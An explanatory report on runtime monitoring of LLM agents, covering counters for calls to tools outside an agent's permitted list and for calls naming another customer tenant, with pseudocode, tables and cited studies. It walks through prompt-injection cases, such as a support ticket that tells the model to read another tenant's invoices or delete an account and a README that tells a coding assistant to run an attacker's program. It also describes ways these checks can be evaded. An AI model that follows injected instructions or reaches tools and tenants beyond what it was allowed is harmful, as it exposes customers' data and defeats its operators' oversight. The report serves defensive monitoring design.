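# Runtime signals for out-of-scope tool calls and cross-tenant access by LLM agents

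## How an agent calls a tool, and what scope and tenant mean

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a system that runs an LLM in a loop with other software, which acts on some of that text, for example by querying a database, sending an email or changing a file. Each such operation is a tool. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, and it consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments. The runtime is the software that runs the loop, receives the tool calls and executes them.

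Tool calls pass through the runtime, so it is a natural place to look for two easily defined signs of trouble. An out-of-scope attempt occurs when an agent requests a tool that is not on its permitted list, the set of tools that somebody approved for it. A tenant mismatch can occur in a system that holds the data of several customer organisations, known as tenants, when the agent names a tenant other than the one it is working for. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), a preprint by the developer of the software it describes, proposes a counter for each.

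In this invented example, a software company runs a support agent for its staff. An employee opens a session to handle tenant 17's tickets, which makes 17 the session's bound tenant. The employee also looks after tenants 23 and 31, and has a credential that gives access to all three. The agent's permitted list contains `search_tickets`, `read_invoice` and `send_reply`. The runtime also holds `delete_account`, which belongs to a different agent and is not on this list. One of tenant 17's tickets begins as an ordinary complaint about a late refund. Further down, somebody has written a paragraph intended for the model, not the employee, requesting that the reply include tenant 23's latest invoices.

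### The path of a call

A model must know that a tool exists before requesting it. Many systems handle this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that tool servers use to advertise tools and receive calls. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, though downloads don't measure the number of running agents. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the runtime sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and input schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. For `read_invoice`, the schema might require a whole number called `tenant_id` and a string called `invoice_id`. The runtime then places these definitions in the model's context, the text the model works from.

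A server may filter the tool list based on the credential sent with the request, so an operator can leave `delete_account` off the support agent's list. This helps, but the model can still produce the name of an unlisted tool, for instance because a ticket contained it, unless the runtime or the model provider restricts the output to listed names.

Next, the model writes a structured request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The application's code performs the operation, or Anthropic's servers do for some tools. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three parts of the request: an identifier that later pairs the result with the request, the tool's name, and an object holding the arguments.

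At this stage the tool has not run. The application still has to parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether to accept the call. *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, an Aalto University course text, treats this separation between request and execution as one of the main safeguards in such systems. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes the model as an "untrusted code generator". Validation against the schema can reject a `tenant_id` of "seventeen", but it accepts 23 when the correct tenant is 17, because both are whole numbers.

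The runtime now matches the requested name to code it can run. This step is called the dispatch point. The name may belong to a tool on the agent's permitted list, or it may match no tool, in which case an MCP server returns an "Unknown tool" error. It may also belong to a real tool that this agent isn't approved to use, such as `delete_account`. If the runtime keeps one register of tools for all its agents, the lookup for `delete_account` succeeds, and only a separate check against the agent's own list will stop the call.

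The tool's name is followed by its arguments, which the runtime joins to an identity, a credential and a session at the binding point. This turns `tenant_id: 23` from a number with no authority into a request for tenant 23's data, backed by the employee's credential. The session records that the employee is working on tenant 17. That record must now be kept outside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs continuity between calls issues a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in later calls as an ordinary argument. A tool server may therefore receive a credential valid for three tenants and an argument naming one of them, with no record of which tenant the session was for. It can check whether the credential covers tenant 23, but it cannot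 tell that the session was for tenant 17 unless the runtime passes that information along or the credential contains it.

Finally, the tool runs and its result enters the model's context, where it can influence the next call. The attacker's injected paragraph arrives in such a result when the employee asks for a summary of open tickets and the model calls `search_tickets` for tenant 17.

A monitor can sit at several places along this path, and the place determines what it can observe.

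| Place | What a monitor can observe there | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of tools | Which tools the server offers to this agent | Any call |
| Dispatch point | The requested tool name and the agent's identity | The authority that the call will use |
| Binding point | Arguments, credential, session and bound tenant | The reason for the call |
| Tool server or database | The operation as it actually runs | The bound tenant, unless someone passes it on |
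| Return of the result | The data that come back, injected text included | A chance to prevent the read |

Quadri puts the counter for out-of-scope attempts at the dispatch point and the counter for tenant mismatches at the binding point, which is where the relevant facts first come together. In the access-control literature, a component on this path that can also refuse a call is called a policy enforcement point. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the decision whether to allow a call should be made at the time of the call. They consider a broad credential granted at the start of a session insufficient because the model that picks the action, the person who asked for the work, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties.

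### The permitted list, the entitlement and the task

"Out of scope" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The permitted list names the tools the agent may call. The operator, meaning the organisation that sets up the agent, writes this list, and it normally stays the same for every user. The entitlement is the set of all tenants whose data a user or credential may lawfully reach, and an identity system maintains it. For the employee in the example, it is {17, 23, 31}. The task is what the person asked for, here a summary of tenant 17's tickets and perhaps a reply about the refund. It exists as a sentence in the conversation and as the employee's intention.

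None of these contains the others. Surapani and colleagues point out that an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use, and that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. The bound tenant is meant to put one part of the task in a form that a machine can compare. It specifies whose data the task concerns, but not what the agent should do with that data.

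If *E* is the entitlement, *b* the bound tenant and *t* the tenant named in a call, an ordinary access check asks whether *t* is a member of *E*. The test for a mismatch asks whether *t* differs from *b*. For *t* = 23 the access check passes and the mismatch test fires. The gap between these tests is the subject of Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a preprint by the builders of the tenant-isolation system that it evaluates. They write the data that a caller *p* can reach through a manipulated agent as

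Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over every *t* in *E*(*p*),

where Rows(*t*) stands for tenant *t*'s records. One successful manipulation therefore exposes the whole entitlement and not just the tenant in hand. For an employee with a single tenant the two coincide. For someone who manages a large portfolio of customers they are very far apart, and Baig and colleagues report that the system they studied has both sorts of user.

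Five possible calls by the support agent show how the boundaries come apart. Suppose that every tool takes a tenant number.

| Call | Tool on the permitted list | Tenant in the entitlement | Tenant is the bound tenant | Serves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets`, tenant 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `delete_account`, tenant 17 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_invoice`, tenant 23 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
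| `read_invoice`, tenant 40 | Yes | No | No | No |
| `send_reply`, tenant 17, with private invoice data to a stranger's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An ordinary access check blocks the call for tenant 40 but allows the call for tenant 23. Only comparing tenant 23 with the bound tenant reveals the problem with that call. The misdirected reply passes every lookup-based check.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

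The paragraph in the ticket is a prompt injection, which is text placed where the model will read it to change what the model does. Dehghantanha separates the direct form, in which the attacker types into the agent's own input, from the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves. In one of the survey's scenarios, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. The project's README file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The assistant has a tool for running shell commands, and it adds the instruction to its plan. The attacker achieves this without access to the user's machine.

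Security researchers knew the underlying pattern long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave a compiler, the program that translates users' code, a licence to write files in its directory, SYSX, so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the company's billing information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

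Every check worked as designed, and Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write files outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse all of SYSX, because somebody with legitimate access might want a file there. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler worked with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. A program that has legitimate authority and ends up using it on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy.

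The support agent fits the pattern closely. The attacker supplies a name, "23", and the agent acts on it with the authority of the employee's credential, so the access check passes, as the licence check did at Tymshare.

Accepting a tenant number as an argument is riskier when the caller is an agent. Services have done this for decades without much harm, which Baig and colleagues attribute to a rarely stated assumption that, for a given caller, the program's source code determines the argument. A billing script on the company's server sends 17 because a programmer wrote a line that takes the number from the session. To get 23 into that field, an attacker has to alter the script or steal the credential. A model samples the value from a probability distribution that depends on everything in its context, including the ticket. An interface that was safe for years can therefore become unsafe,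 without any change to its code, because a model has started to write the arguments.

Baig and colleagues call such an intermediary a stochastic deputy, which they define by three properties. It holds more authority than a given request needs and selects which part to use. Its selection process doesn't guarantee a correct choice. It also receives instructions and data through one channel, so it may follow an attacker's instruction instead of the user's. On this account, telling the model to touch only tenant 17 just adds another instruction to that channel, and the model may not follow it. Clean test runs can put an upper limit on the likely failure rate but can't show that it is zero. For instance, 300 clean trials are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

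Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one. Baig and colleagues doubt that this remedy works for LLM agents, because they think it presumes a deputy that can tell instructions from data. That seems too strong, because a model whose session contains only a reference to tenant 17's data can't read tenant 23's, whatever the ticket's text leads it to attempt. Their objection does hold when one session contains references to all three tenants' data and the model chooses among them. For servers that authenticate their callers, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and recommends that the server check the caller's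 authorization against it on every call.

### Blocking, recording, and two kinds of error

A runtime can refuse a suspicious call, log it, do both or do neither. People often speak of "catching" a call without making clear which they mean. The MCP specification recommends having a human who can deny calls and logging tool use for later audit. In Quadri's system, a gate can allow, block, redact or throttle an action, or flag it for review, and the system logs every verdict.

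If the runtime rejects the call to `delete_account` without recording it, the account is safe, but the operator never learns that somebody is sending tickets with instructions in them. If the runtime records the read of tenant 23's invoices but lets it proceed, the attempt is counted, but the reply may already have been sent by the time anyone looks at the count. A count of out-of-scope attempts should include every attempt, whether or not the runtime blocked it.

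Blocking can still affect the count indirectly. A refusal produces an error message, and under MCP the runtime should pass tool execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Passing back other errors, such as an unknown tool name, is optional. With the same attacker and model, one injected paragraph might therefore lead to a single refused call in one system and half a dozen in another.

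A monitor can miss an event it should have signalled, or raise a false alarm by signalling when no such event occurred. The miss rate is the number of missed events divided by all events the monitor should have signalled, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by all harmless calls. Both rates depend on what the operator wants to detect. For example, if the employee asks mid-session whether tenant 23 received the same refund, the agent may well call `read_invoice` for tenant 23. A counter of tenant mismatches should count that call, but an attack alert based on that count would be a false alarm. If the aim is to detect attacks, both counters miss the reply that sends invoice data to a stranger's address, even though each works as defined.

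Baig and colleagues argue that detection can't be the main defence, because multiplying the miss rate by the number of production requests gives an expected number of disclosures above zero. The miss rate should be multiplied by the number of attacks instead, which nobody knows for most systems, but the argument still broadly holds. With a miss rate of 1% and a thousand injected calls a year, an operator that relies on detection alone should expect about ten to get through.

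## Counting attempts to call tools outside the permitted list

Suppose the paragraph hidden in tenant 17's ticket instead contains an instruction to close the customer's account by calling `delete_account`, the tool that the runtime holds for another agent. If the model follows the instruction, the call reaches the dispatch point.

### The check at the dispatch point

In this pseudocode for the check, `register` holds every tool the runtime can run. `agent.permitted` lists the tools the agent may call, with a fingerprint of each tool as it was when somebody approved it.

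```
def check(call, agent, user):
    name = normalise(call.name)

    if name not in register:
        reason = "no_such_tool"
    elif name not in agent.permitted:
        reason = "not_on_list"
    elif not roles_allow(user, name):
        reason = "role_refused"
    elif fingerprint(name) != agent.permitted[name]:
        reason = "contract_changed"
    else:
        reason = "ok"

    label = name if name in register else "unknown"
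    counter[agent.id, reason, label] += 1

    decision = "pass" if reason == "ok" else "refuse"
    write_record(call.id, agent.id, user.id,
                 call.name, call.arguments, reason, decision)
    return decision
```

Normalising a tool name removes differences that don't affect which tool would run, such as stray spaces or, in a runtime that ignores case, capital letters. The check must use the same rule as the lookup that follows it. If the lookup ignores case but the check doesn't, a call to `Delete_Account` passes a check against a list that forbids `delete_account`, and the tool runs. A check against a permitted list would still block the call, but would give it the wrong reason code.

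Normalising should not include correcting spelling. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gives `read_files` as a typical near miss for `read_file`. A runtime that silently picks the nearest real name will run a tool the model didn't request, and the mistake won't be counted. When a runtime merges the tools of several MCP servers into one list, two servers may offer tools with the same name, so the check has to compare both the server and the tool.

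The `unknown` label protects the monitoring system. Systems such as Prometheus, which collects counters from running software, keep a separate series for every combination of label values. If the runtime copied the model's text into a label, anyone able to write a ticket could create new series without limit. As a general rule, Quadri's software, KYA, limits its categories to closed sets with an explicit "unknown" bucket, and callers can't add to them. The exact name the model wrote belongs in the record instead of the label.

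KYA counts these attempts with `veldt_agent_oos_tool_attempts_total`, where "oos" stands for out of scope. Two modules, `agents.api` and `agents.streaming`, increment the counter. KYA also logs the attempted call with its literal arguments. The gates that allow or refuse calls don't use these counts, so that an agent's past misbehaviour doesn't block its legitimate work later.

Quadri regards attempts to call tools outside the permitted list as the strongest single signal in the system, because they show "intent to act outside the configured capability surface". A failed lookup alone doesn't establish that intent, because several quite different events can produce one.

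### Four events that look alike

| Event | Example | What fails | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is absent from the agent's list | `delete_account` | Lookup in the permitted list | The operator forgot a tool that the job needs |
| The user's role doesn't allow the tool | `read_invoice` in a trainee's session | Comparison of the user's roles with the tool's required roles | The trainee doesn't know the rules |
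| No such tool exists | `close_account` | Lookup in the register | The model guessed a plausible name |
| The tool is listed, but its contract has changed | `send_reply`, which can now copy in outside addresses | Comparison with the approved version | A routine software update |

An out-of-scope attempt is any call to a tool that is not on the permitted list. The count therefore includes calls to both `delete_account`, which is in the register but not on the list, and `close_account`, which is in neither. It excludes role refusals and changed contracts because both involve permitted tools, and the model may have behaved perfectly in either case. After a role refusal, somebody should talk to the trainee or adjust a role. After a contract change, somebody should review the software update.

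Iyer argues that invented names bypass the usual access controls entirely. A risk-based gate has to look up a tool's risk label, and a tool that doesn't exist has no label, so the gate can't refuse the call as too risky. By this argument, the runtime has to check that the tool exists before it applies the gate. That order is sensible, and the pseudocode follows it. But the danger depends on Iyer's assumption that the runtime executes whatever the gate doesn't explicitly reject. Iyer concedes that a runtime that rejects every unknown name already contains the missing check. A plain membership test against *P* also rejects `close_account`, without needing a risk label. The order also matters for counting because it keeps invented names separate from real tools that belong to somebody else.

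Catching changed contracts takes more than a list of approved names, because a name can stay the same while the tool behind it changes. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a checker that ties each approved tool to a contract, a file that sets out the tool's name, its compatible versions, its argument schema, the permissions a caller needs and the strongest side effect the tool may have, from read-only to destructive. The contract also stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, of the approved description of the service behind the tool. Each request goes through up to ten checks with separate reason codes, so `tool_mismatch`, `version_mismatch`, `scope_violation` and `schema_violation` can be counted separately. In a captured example, a request cites the contract for `prom_query` but names `vault.read_secret`, and the gateway refuses it and logs `tool_mismatch`.

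Gupta tested the checker on 45 synthetic cases. It flagged all 35 faulty ones and none of the 10 sound ones, while validating the arguments alone caught 8 of the 35. The faults correspond closely to the checks, so the result mostly confirms that the code implements its rules. Gupta doesn't claim a false-alarm rate for production traffic.

The checker has two limits for counting changed contracts. It computes the hash of the approved description only when it starts. When Gupta edited a description while the gateway was running, the gateway's decisions stayed the same until a restart. A service that changes its behaviour but not its description also produces no event. For example, if an update lets `send_reply` copy in outside addresses and nobody revises the description, the counter stays at zero.

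### How one call becomes several counts

Quadri's worked example mixes up two of these events. A bank runs a Loan Triage Agent, which delegates work to a Risk Review Agent. A loan application contains injected text, and the Risk Review Agent tries to call `export_applicant_pii_to_external`, which is not on its permitted list. Three signals fire: a role refusal, a policy violation from the gate that checks actions, and an out-of-scope attempt.

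The stated reason for the role refusal is that the tool isn't in the agent's tools list. That supports only the out-of-scope label, because the role check, as Quadri defines it, compares the user's roles with the roles the tool requires and doesn't use the agent's list. The bank employee may also have lacked the required role, in which case both labels would be right.

An operator who adds up the three counters will count one call as three events. The call also lowers the trust scores of both the agent that made it and the agent that delegated to it, although elsewhere in the paper only the delegating agent's score drops. The duplication also distorts the scoring, because Quadri's method treats several kinds of signal as worse than one kind repeated. The example log entry gives the tool a different name, `export_pii_external`. This is presumably shorthand, but in a live system a count grouped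 by name would show two tools.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, avoid duplicates by design. Their specification for gateways between agents and applications puts the checks in a fixed order, and a gateway can take its reason code from the first one that fails. For a request *r* and ordered checks *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the code comes from check

*i*\* = min{ *i* | *pᵢ*(*r*) = false }.

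Each refused call then has exactly one label, which hides anything else that was wrong with it. OpenPort checks the rate limit before permissions. If injected text sends an agent into a loop of forbidden calls, the log will show some `agent.scope_denied` events followed by a long run of `agent.rate_limited`, so the count of forbidden calls will level off when the attack is busiest.

Gupta's checker records every violation and uses the last of the most severe ones as the headline reason. Under its default settings, a request with an outdated version and a missing permission gets the headline `scope_violation`. A checker that reports the first failure would label the same request a version mismatch, so counts by headline reason aren't comparable between the two systems unless the analyst goes back to the full records.

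HTTP status codes, which web services return with every response, are a poor substitute for reason codes. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (Salapa, 2026) includes code for a company gateway that returns 403 ("forbidden") when an agent calls a tool outside the caller's set. According to a comment in the code, the 403 means that the tool exists but isn't for this caller. However, the code searches only the caller's own filtered catalogue, so it also returns 403 for an invented tool name. It returns 403 when a human reviewer turns down a call, too. Gupta's decision service returns 200, the code for success, even when its decision is to block, so a count of HTTP errors would miss every block.

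The simplest fix is for the runtime to attach all the reasons to the identifier that comes with every tool call, then count distinct identifiers. Counting distinct sessions also helps. If the support model requests `delete_account`, is refused and tries twice more, that makes three attempts in one session, and probably one incident.

### Whose list the runtime consults

The pseudocode defines the permitted list per agent, as KYA does, so `delete_account` is out of scope in every session and counts from different weeks are comparable until somebody edits the list. If an administrator adds `delete_account` on Tuesday, the same injected paragraph produces no event on Wednesday. KYA computes a hash over 18 fields of the agent's definition, including its tools, so editing the list changes the hash. If the runtime stores this hash with each record, an analyst can see which version of the list applied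 to each count.

Other systems derive the list from whoever is behind the request. Salapa's gateway looks up the caller's groups in the company directory. OpenPort works from the permissions of a registered application *a*, and defines the tools visible to it as

VisibleTools(*a*) = { *t* ∈ *T* | ReqScopes(*t*) ⊆ Scopes(*a*) and PolicyAllows(*a*, *t*) },

where *T* is the set of all tools, ReqScopes(*t*) the permissions that tool *t* requires and Scopes(*a*) those that the application holds.

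A list based only on the user's rights has a serious gap when the agent is a confused deputy. If the employee has the right to close accounts, the injected call to `delete_account` matches the list, so the runtime deletes the account and the counter doesn't increase. If a colleague without that right opened the same ticket, the call could produce an event, so the count depends on who opens the ticket.

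A permitted list that depends on the user's access can also change during a run. Salapa's agents fetch their tool catalogue once per run, but the gateway recalculates the permitted list at each call. If an administrator removes the user from a group mid-run, the model may call a tool that is still in its catalogue and be refused. The log then contains an out-of-scope attempt, even though there was no attacker and the model made no mistake.

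The narrowest lists permit only the tools needed for the current task. Iyer describes a type of gate that recomputes the visible tools at every step. For "summarise the open tickets", the list might contain only `search_tickets`. A call to `read_invoice` would then count as out of scope, even though the agent's general list allows it. A narrow list can expose misuse that a broader one hides, but it also produces more false alarms. If the employee adds "and check the last invoice", the list is out of date until something updates it. If the model updates it after reading the ticket, the attacker's paragraph can influence the list too.

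A runtime can apply several lists at once and allow a call only if the tool is on all of them. The record should then show which list blocked the call, since a `delete_account` call blocked by the agent's list deserves more attention than a `read_invoice` call blocked by a list made for one sentence.

### Wrong names without an attacker

Models sometimes name tools that they don't have, even when nobody is attacking them. *MCP-Bench* (2025) provides a baseline for how often this happens. It tested 20 models on 104 tasks, using 28 MCP servers with 250 tools in total. Each task also came with ten irrelevant servers, which added more than 100 tools. The share of a model's calls that named an available tool ranged from 96.0% for Amazon's Nova Micro to 100.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. It was 99.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 97.7% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

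Even with scores this high, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would see about 70 wrong tool names daily at o3's rate and 400 at Nova Micro's. One real injection a day would be hard to find among them. These figures are probably too high for a support agent with three tools and a current model, because *MCP-Bench* deliberately gave models many tools to choose from and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

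More recent studies mostly measure other things. Iyer tested ten hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on prompts designed to cause errors. Each model was given 10 tools out of a register of 100. With no restriction on what they could write, the ten models together made 34 calls to nonexistent tools. Size didn't help much. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had nearly the same overall error rate as the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. Because the prompts were adversarial, the results show that both leading and small models can still make such errors, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

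Published "hallucination rates" for tool use can mislead here because they usually include errors other than naming an unavailable tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts a selection error when the model names a tool outside the available set or names an available tool that is wrong for the query. A runtime can detect an unavailable tool by looking up its name, but detecting a wrong choice among available tools requires the correct answer, which is available in a benchmark but not in production.

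*StateMirror* (2026) reports that 43.9% of 4,398 recorded runs by coding agents contained at least one hallucinated tool call. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones. But these are percentages of whole runs, each of which can contain many calls. The paper also links the errors to poor grounding in the agent's environment, which could include trying to open a file that doesn't exist. The dispatch check would pass such a call because its tool name is valid.

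Separate reason codes remove much of this noise. Most names that a model invents will match nothing in the register and fall under `no_such_tool`, which leaves `not_on_list` for real tools that belong to other agents. But a model could guess an obvious name like `delete_account` that matches a real tool, and its harmless mistake would fall under `not_on_list`. An attacker who has never seen the register may wrongly guess `close_account`, and that attack would fall under `no_such_tool` with the harmless mistakes.

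The session's text is a better clue. If the tool's exact name appears in a ticket that the model read just before the call, injection is the likely explanation. If the name appears nowhere in the session, the model probably made it up. The count itself doesn't establish intent in either case, so Quadri's reading of the signal seems too strong for a single event.

### When the model cannot write the name

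Everything so far assumes that the model can write any tool name. Many systems restrict which names it can write, and the two ways of doing this affect the count very differently.

Salapa's gateway and OpenPort both leave hidden tools out of the catalogue that the model sees, and both check again when a call arrives. Salapa's gateway returns a 404 ("not found") when an agent asks for a hidden tool's description and a 403 ("forbidden") when it calls the tool. The second check is necessary because the agent can still read a hidden tool's name in a ticket. Hiding tools also makes each attempt to call one more suspicious, because a model that has never seen `delete_account` in its catalogue has few innocent reasons to request it.

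Restricting the output goes further, because the software that generates the model's text then accepts only tool names from the supplied list. A model that follows the injected paragraph still can't call `delete_account`, so the counter reads zero whether the model ignored the attacker or would have complied if it could.

In Iyer's experiment, ten models produced 34 calls to nonexistent tools when writing freely, but only 3 through an interface that enforces the list. All 3 came from the two weakest open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, which requested a tool called `grant_admin`. The Claude models improved partly by making no call at all, which a counter can't distinguish from making a correct one.

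When an operator switches to an enforced interface, the count should therefore fall sharply even if the attacks continue as before, so the lower count is not evidence of fewer attacks. It also isn't comparable with the count from another agent on an unrestricted interface. The switch is still worth making because it prevents the model from making calls to tools outside the permitted list that could do damage.

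The ticket that demands the deletion of an account can leave quite different traces, depending on how the operator has built the system.

| System | What a compliant model might write | What the counter shows |
|---|---|---|
| Any name allowed, list fixed per agent | `delete_account` | One `not_on_list` event per try |
| The same, but the attacker guessed the name | `close_account` | One `no_such_tool` event per try |
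| Output restricted to listed names | `send_reply`, telling the customer that the account will close | Nothing |
| List drawn only from the rights of an employee who may close accounts | `delete_account` | Nothing, and the account is gone |
| One general tool for the whole customer database | `crm_request`, with a delete instruction in its arguments | Nothing, and the account may be gone |

Salapa recommends general tools of this kind. Each system gets a single request tool instead of separate tools for listing, reading and deleting, and the model composes whatever operation it needs. A company then doesn't have to maintain hundreds of small tools, and Salapa argues that models already know the common business interfaces well enough to write the requests. The main safeguard on individual calls is a field in which the model must declare whether the call is risky. If it declares a risk, a second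 instance of the agent reviews the call, followed by a person if necessary. A model influenced by the ticket might not declare the risk. The dispatch counter also can't distinguish reading an account from deleting it, because both calls now have the same tool name.

A call's arguments can reveal misuse even when the tool is permitted. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that intercepts each call before it runs and gives the content of the arguments priority over the tool's name. In one example, a query sent to a permitted database tool, `execute_sql`, ends with a command to drop the audit log. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a set assembled by its builders. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition. At 10,000 calls a day, that rate would produce 120 false alarms, more than o3's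 wrong tool names would cause at the same volume.

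## Detecting calls that name another tenant

The hidden paragraph in the original ticket contains an instruction to fetch tenant 23's latest invoices. A model that follows it calls `read_invoice`, which is on the support agent's permitted list, so the dispatch check allows the call. Only the argument `tenant_id: 23` is wrong, and the runtime can first detect this at the binding point.

### The check at the binding point

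This pseudocode compares the tenant named in the call with the tenant for which the employee opened the session.

```
def check_tenant(call, session, user):
    bound = session.bound_tenant
    named = call.arguments.get("tenant_id")

    if named is None:
        reason = "no_tenant_named"
    elif not fullmatch("[1-9][0-9]*", str(named)):
        reason = "malformed_tenant"
    elif int(named) == bound:
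        reason = "ok"
    elif int(named) in user.entitlement:
        reason = "mismatch_entitled"
    else:
        reason = "mismatch_not_entitled"

    counter[session.agent_id, reason] += 1
    write_record(call.id, session.id, named, bound, reason)
    return reason
```

The function returns a reason, and a separate policy decides whether to refuse the call. KYA's counter for these events, `veldt_agent_cross_tenant_attempts_total`, corresponds to the combined count of the two mismatch codes. Counting them separately helps because an ordinary access check allows `mismatch_entitled` calls, so that code may be the operator's only warning.

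The comparison works only if the model, which writes the tenant in the call, can't also change the bound tenant. The runtime can set the bound tenant when the employee picks tenant 17 on a screen, and keep it in memory that the agent's tools can't reach. Or the identity provider can put it in a signed token. The server that Baig and colleagues describe reads a user's tenants only from a token whose signature it has verified, and a proxy in front of it strips any identity headers the client sends. OpenPort, the gateway specification by Zhu and colleagues, also forbids servers to treat a tenant identifier supplied by the client as the source of truth.

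If the handles that MCP servers issue in place of sessions carry the bound tenant, the check can miss a cross-tenant call. A model that has seen handles for tenants 17 and 23 can send the handle for tenant 23 with `tenant_id: 23`, and the check reports no mismatch because the two values agree.

The record should contain both the tenant named in the call and the bound tenant. The audit log in Baig and colleagues' system lists the tables that a query touched but not the filter it applied. So if a query reads the wrong tenant's data and the user is entitled to see that data, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct read.

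### Two tests behind one counter

Quadri describes KYA's tenant counter in two ways. In the main text, it counts calls with a `tenant_id` "outside the agent's scope". In an appendix on the source code, it compares the declared `tenant_id` with the agent's bound tenant. If "scope" means every tenant the agent can reach through the employee's credential, the two tests give different results for the attack in the ticket.

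| Tenant named in the call | Is it outside {17, 23, 31}? | Does it differ from 17? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | No | No |
| 23 | No | Yes |
| 40 | Yes | Yes |

A counter based on the entitlement would add little because it would count only calls that the access check already refuses. The appendix is more specific and gives the location in the code, so it is probably the better guide to what the software does.

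Even the appendix leaves open whether the binding is fixed for each agent or set for each session, because it refers only to the agent's bound tenant. A fixed binding works if every customer has its own copy of the agent. The support agent in the example serves three tenants, so its binding has to change with the session. If it were permanently bound to tenant 17, all legitimate calls for tenants 23 and 31 would count as mismatches.

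Some jobs legitimately need several tenants, such as comparing refunds at tenants 17 and 23. For these, the runtime can bind the session to a set *B* that the employee chooses and count any call whose named tenant *t* is not in *B*. This becomes the strict test when *B* = {17} and the weak test when *B* is the employee's whole entitlement. Widening *B* reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more attacks.

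A reference that is separate from the entitlement also helps when the entitlement is wrong. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) describes a test on Kubernetes, a system for running software on shared clusters of machines. A permission rule for tenant B's area named tenant A's group by mistake, so the permission system let tenant A's user in and logged the access as allowed. The monitor still raised an alert because it checked events against a separate formal model of the tenants. Similarly, if an administrator mistakenly gives the employee access to tenant 40, the entitlement test no longer flags calls to tenant 40, but the comparison with tenant 17 still does.

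Quadri publishes no detection rate for the tenant counter. The paper's test with 1,200 adversarial prompts covers prompt injection, data exfiltration, role confusion, jailbreaks and capability escalation, but has no category for cross-tenant access.

### One tenant written several ways

Before comparing two tenant numbers, the runtime has to put them in the same form. Baig and colleagues found a defect in their own code for reading a user's tenants from group names in the identity system. In Python, the pattern `\d` matches decimal digits from any script, including Arabic-Indic and Devanagari, and `int()` converts them to ordinary numbers. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore grant access to the same tenant. The corrected code accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

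The same defect could cause the tenant check to miss an attack. Suppose the check searches the argument for the digits 0–9, finds none in "٢٣", and treats the call as naming no tenant. The tool then applies `int()` and reads tenant 23's invoices. The pseudocode avoids this by giving malformed values their own reason code, and the runtime should refuse such calls instead of guessing the intended value.

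Mismatched data types instead cause false alarms. The tenants in Baig and colleagues' system are hotels, and one older table stores the hotel's ID as text while the others store it as a number. In Python, the text "17" and the number 17 aren't equal, so comparing them without converting one would report a mismatch on every call.

A call that repeats an argument can also evade the check. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy that checks requests to web applications. Two of 22 attempts to evade it succeeded, one by sending the same parameter twice. The proxy and the application interpreted the duplicates differently, so the attacker could read another user's profile. Ndebugre fixed this by rejecting requests that repeat a parameter relevant to authorization. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, and JSON parsers can also differ in how they handle a repeated key. The runtime should therefore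 parse the arguments once and pass the tool exactly the values it checked.

### Calls that name a record but no tenant

Many tools don't take a tenant number. If `read_invoice` needs only an invoice number, the injected paragraph can lead the agent to request invoice 8841, which belongs to tenant 23. The check labels this call `no_tenant_named`, and KYA's comparison, as Quadri describes it, has no declared tenant to compare.

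Long random identifiers are not enough to prevent cross-tenant access. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 100 vulnerability reports, notes that they are harder to guess but can leak elsewhere in a system. An attacker can then write a leaked identifier into a ticket that the agent reads.

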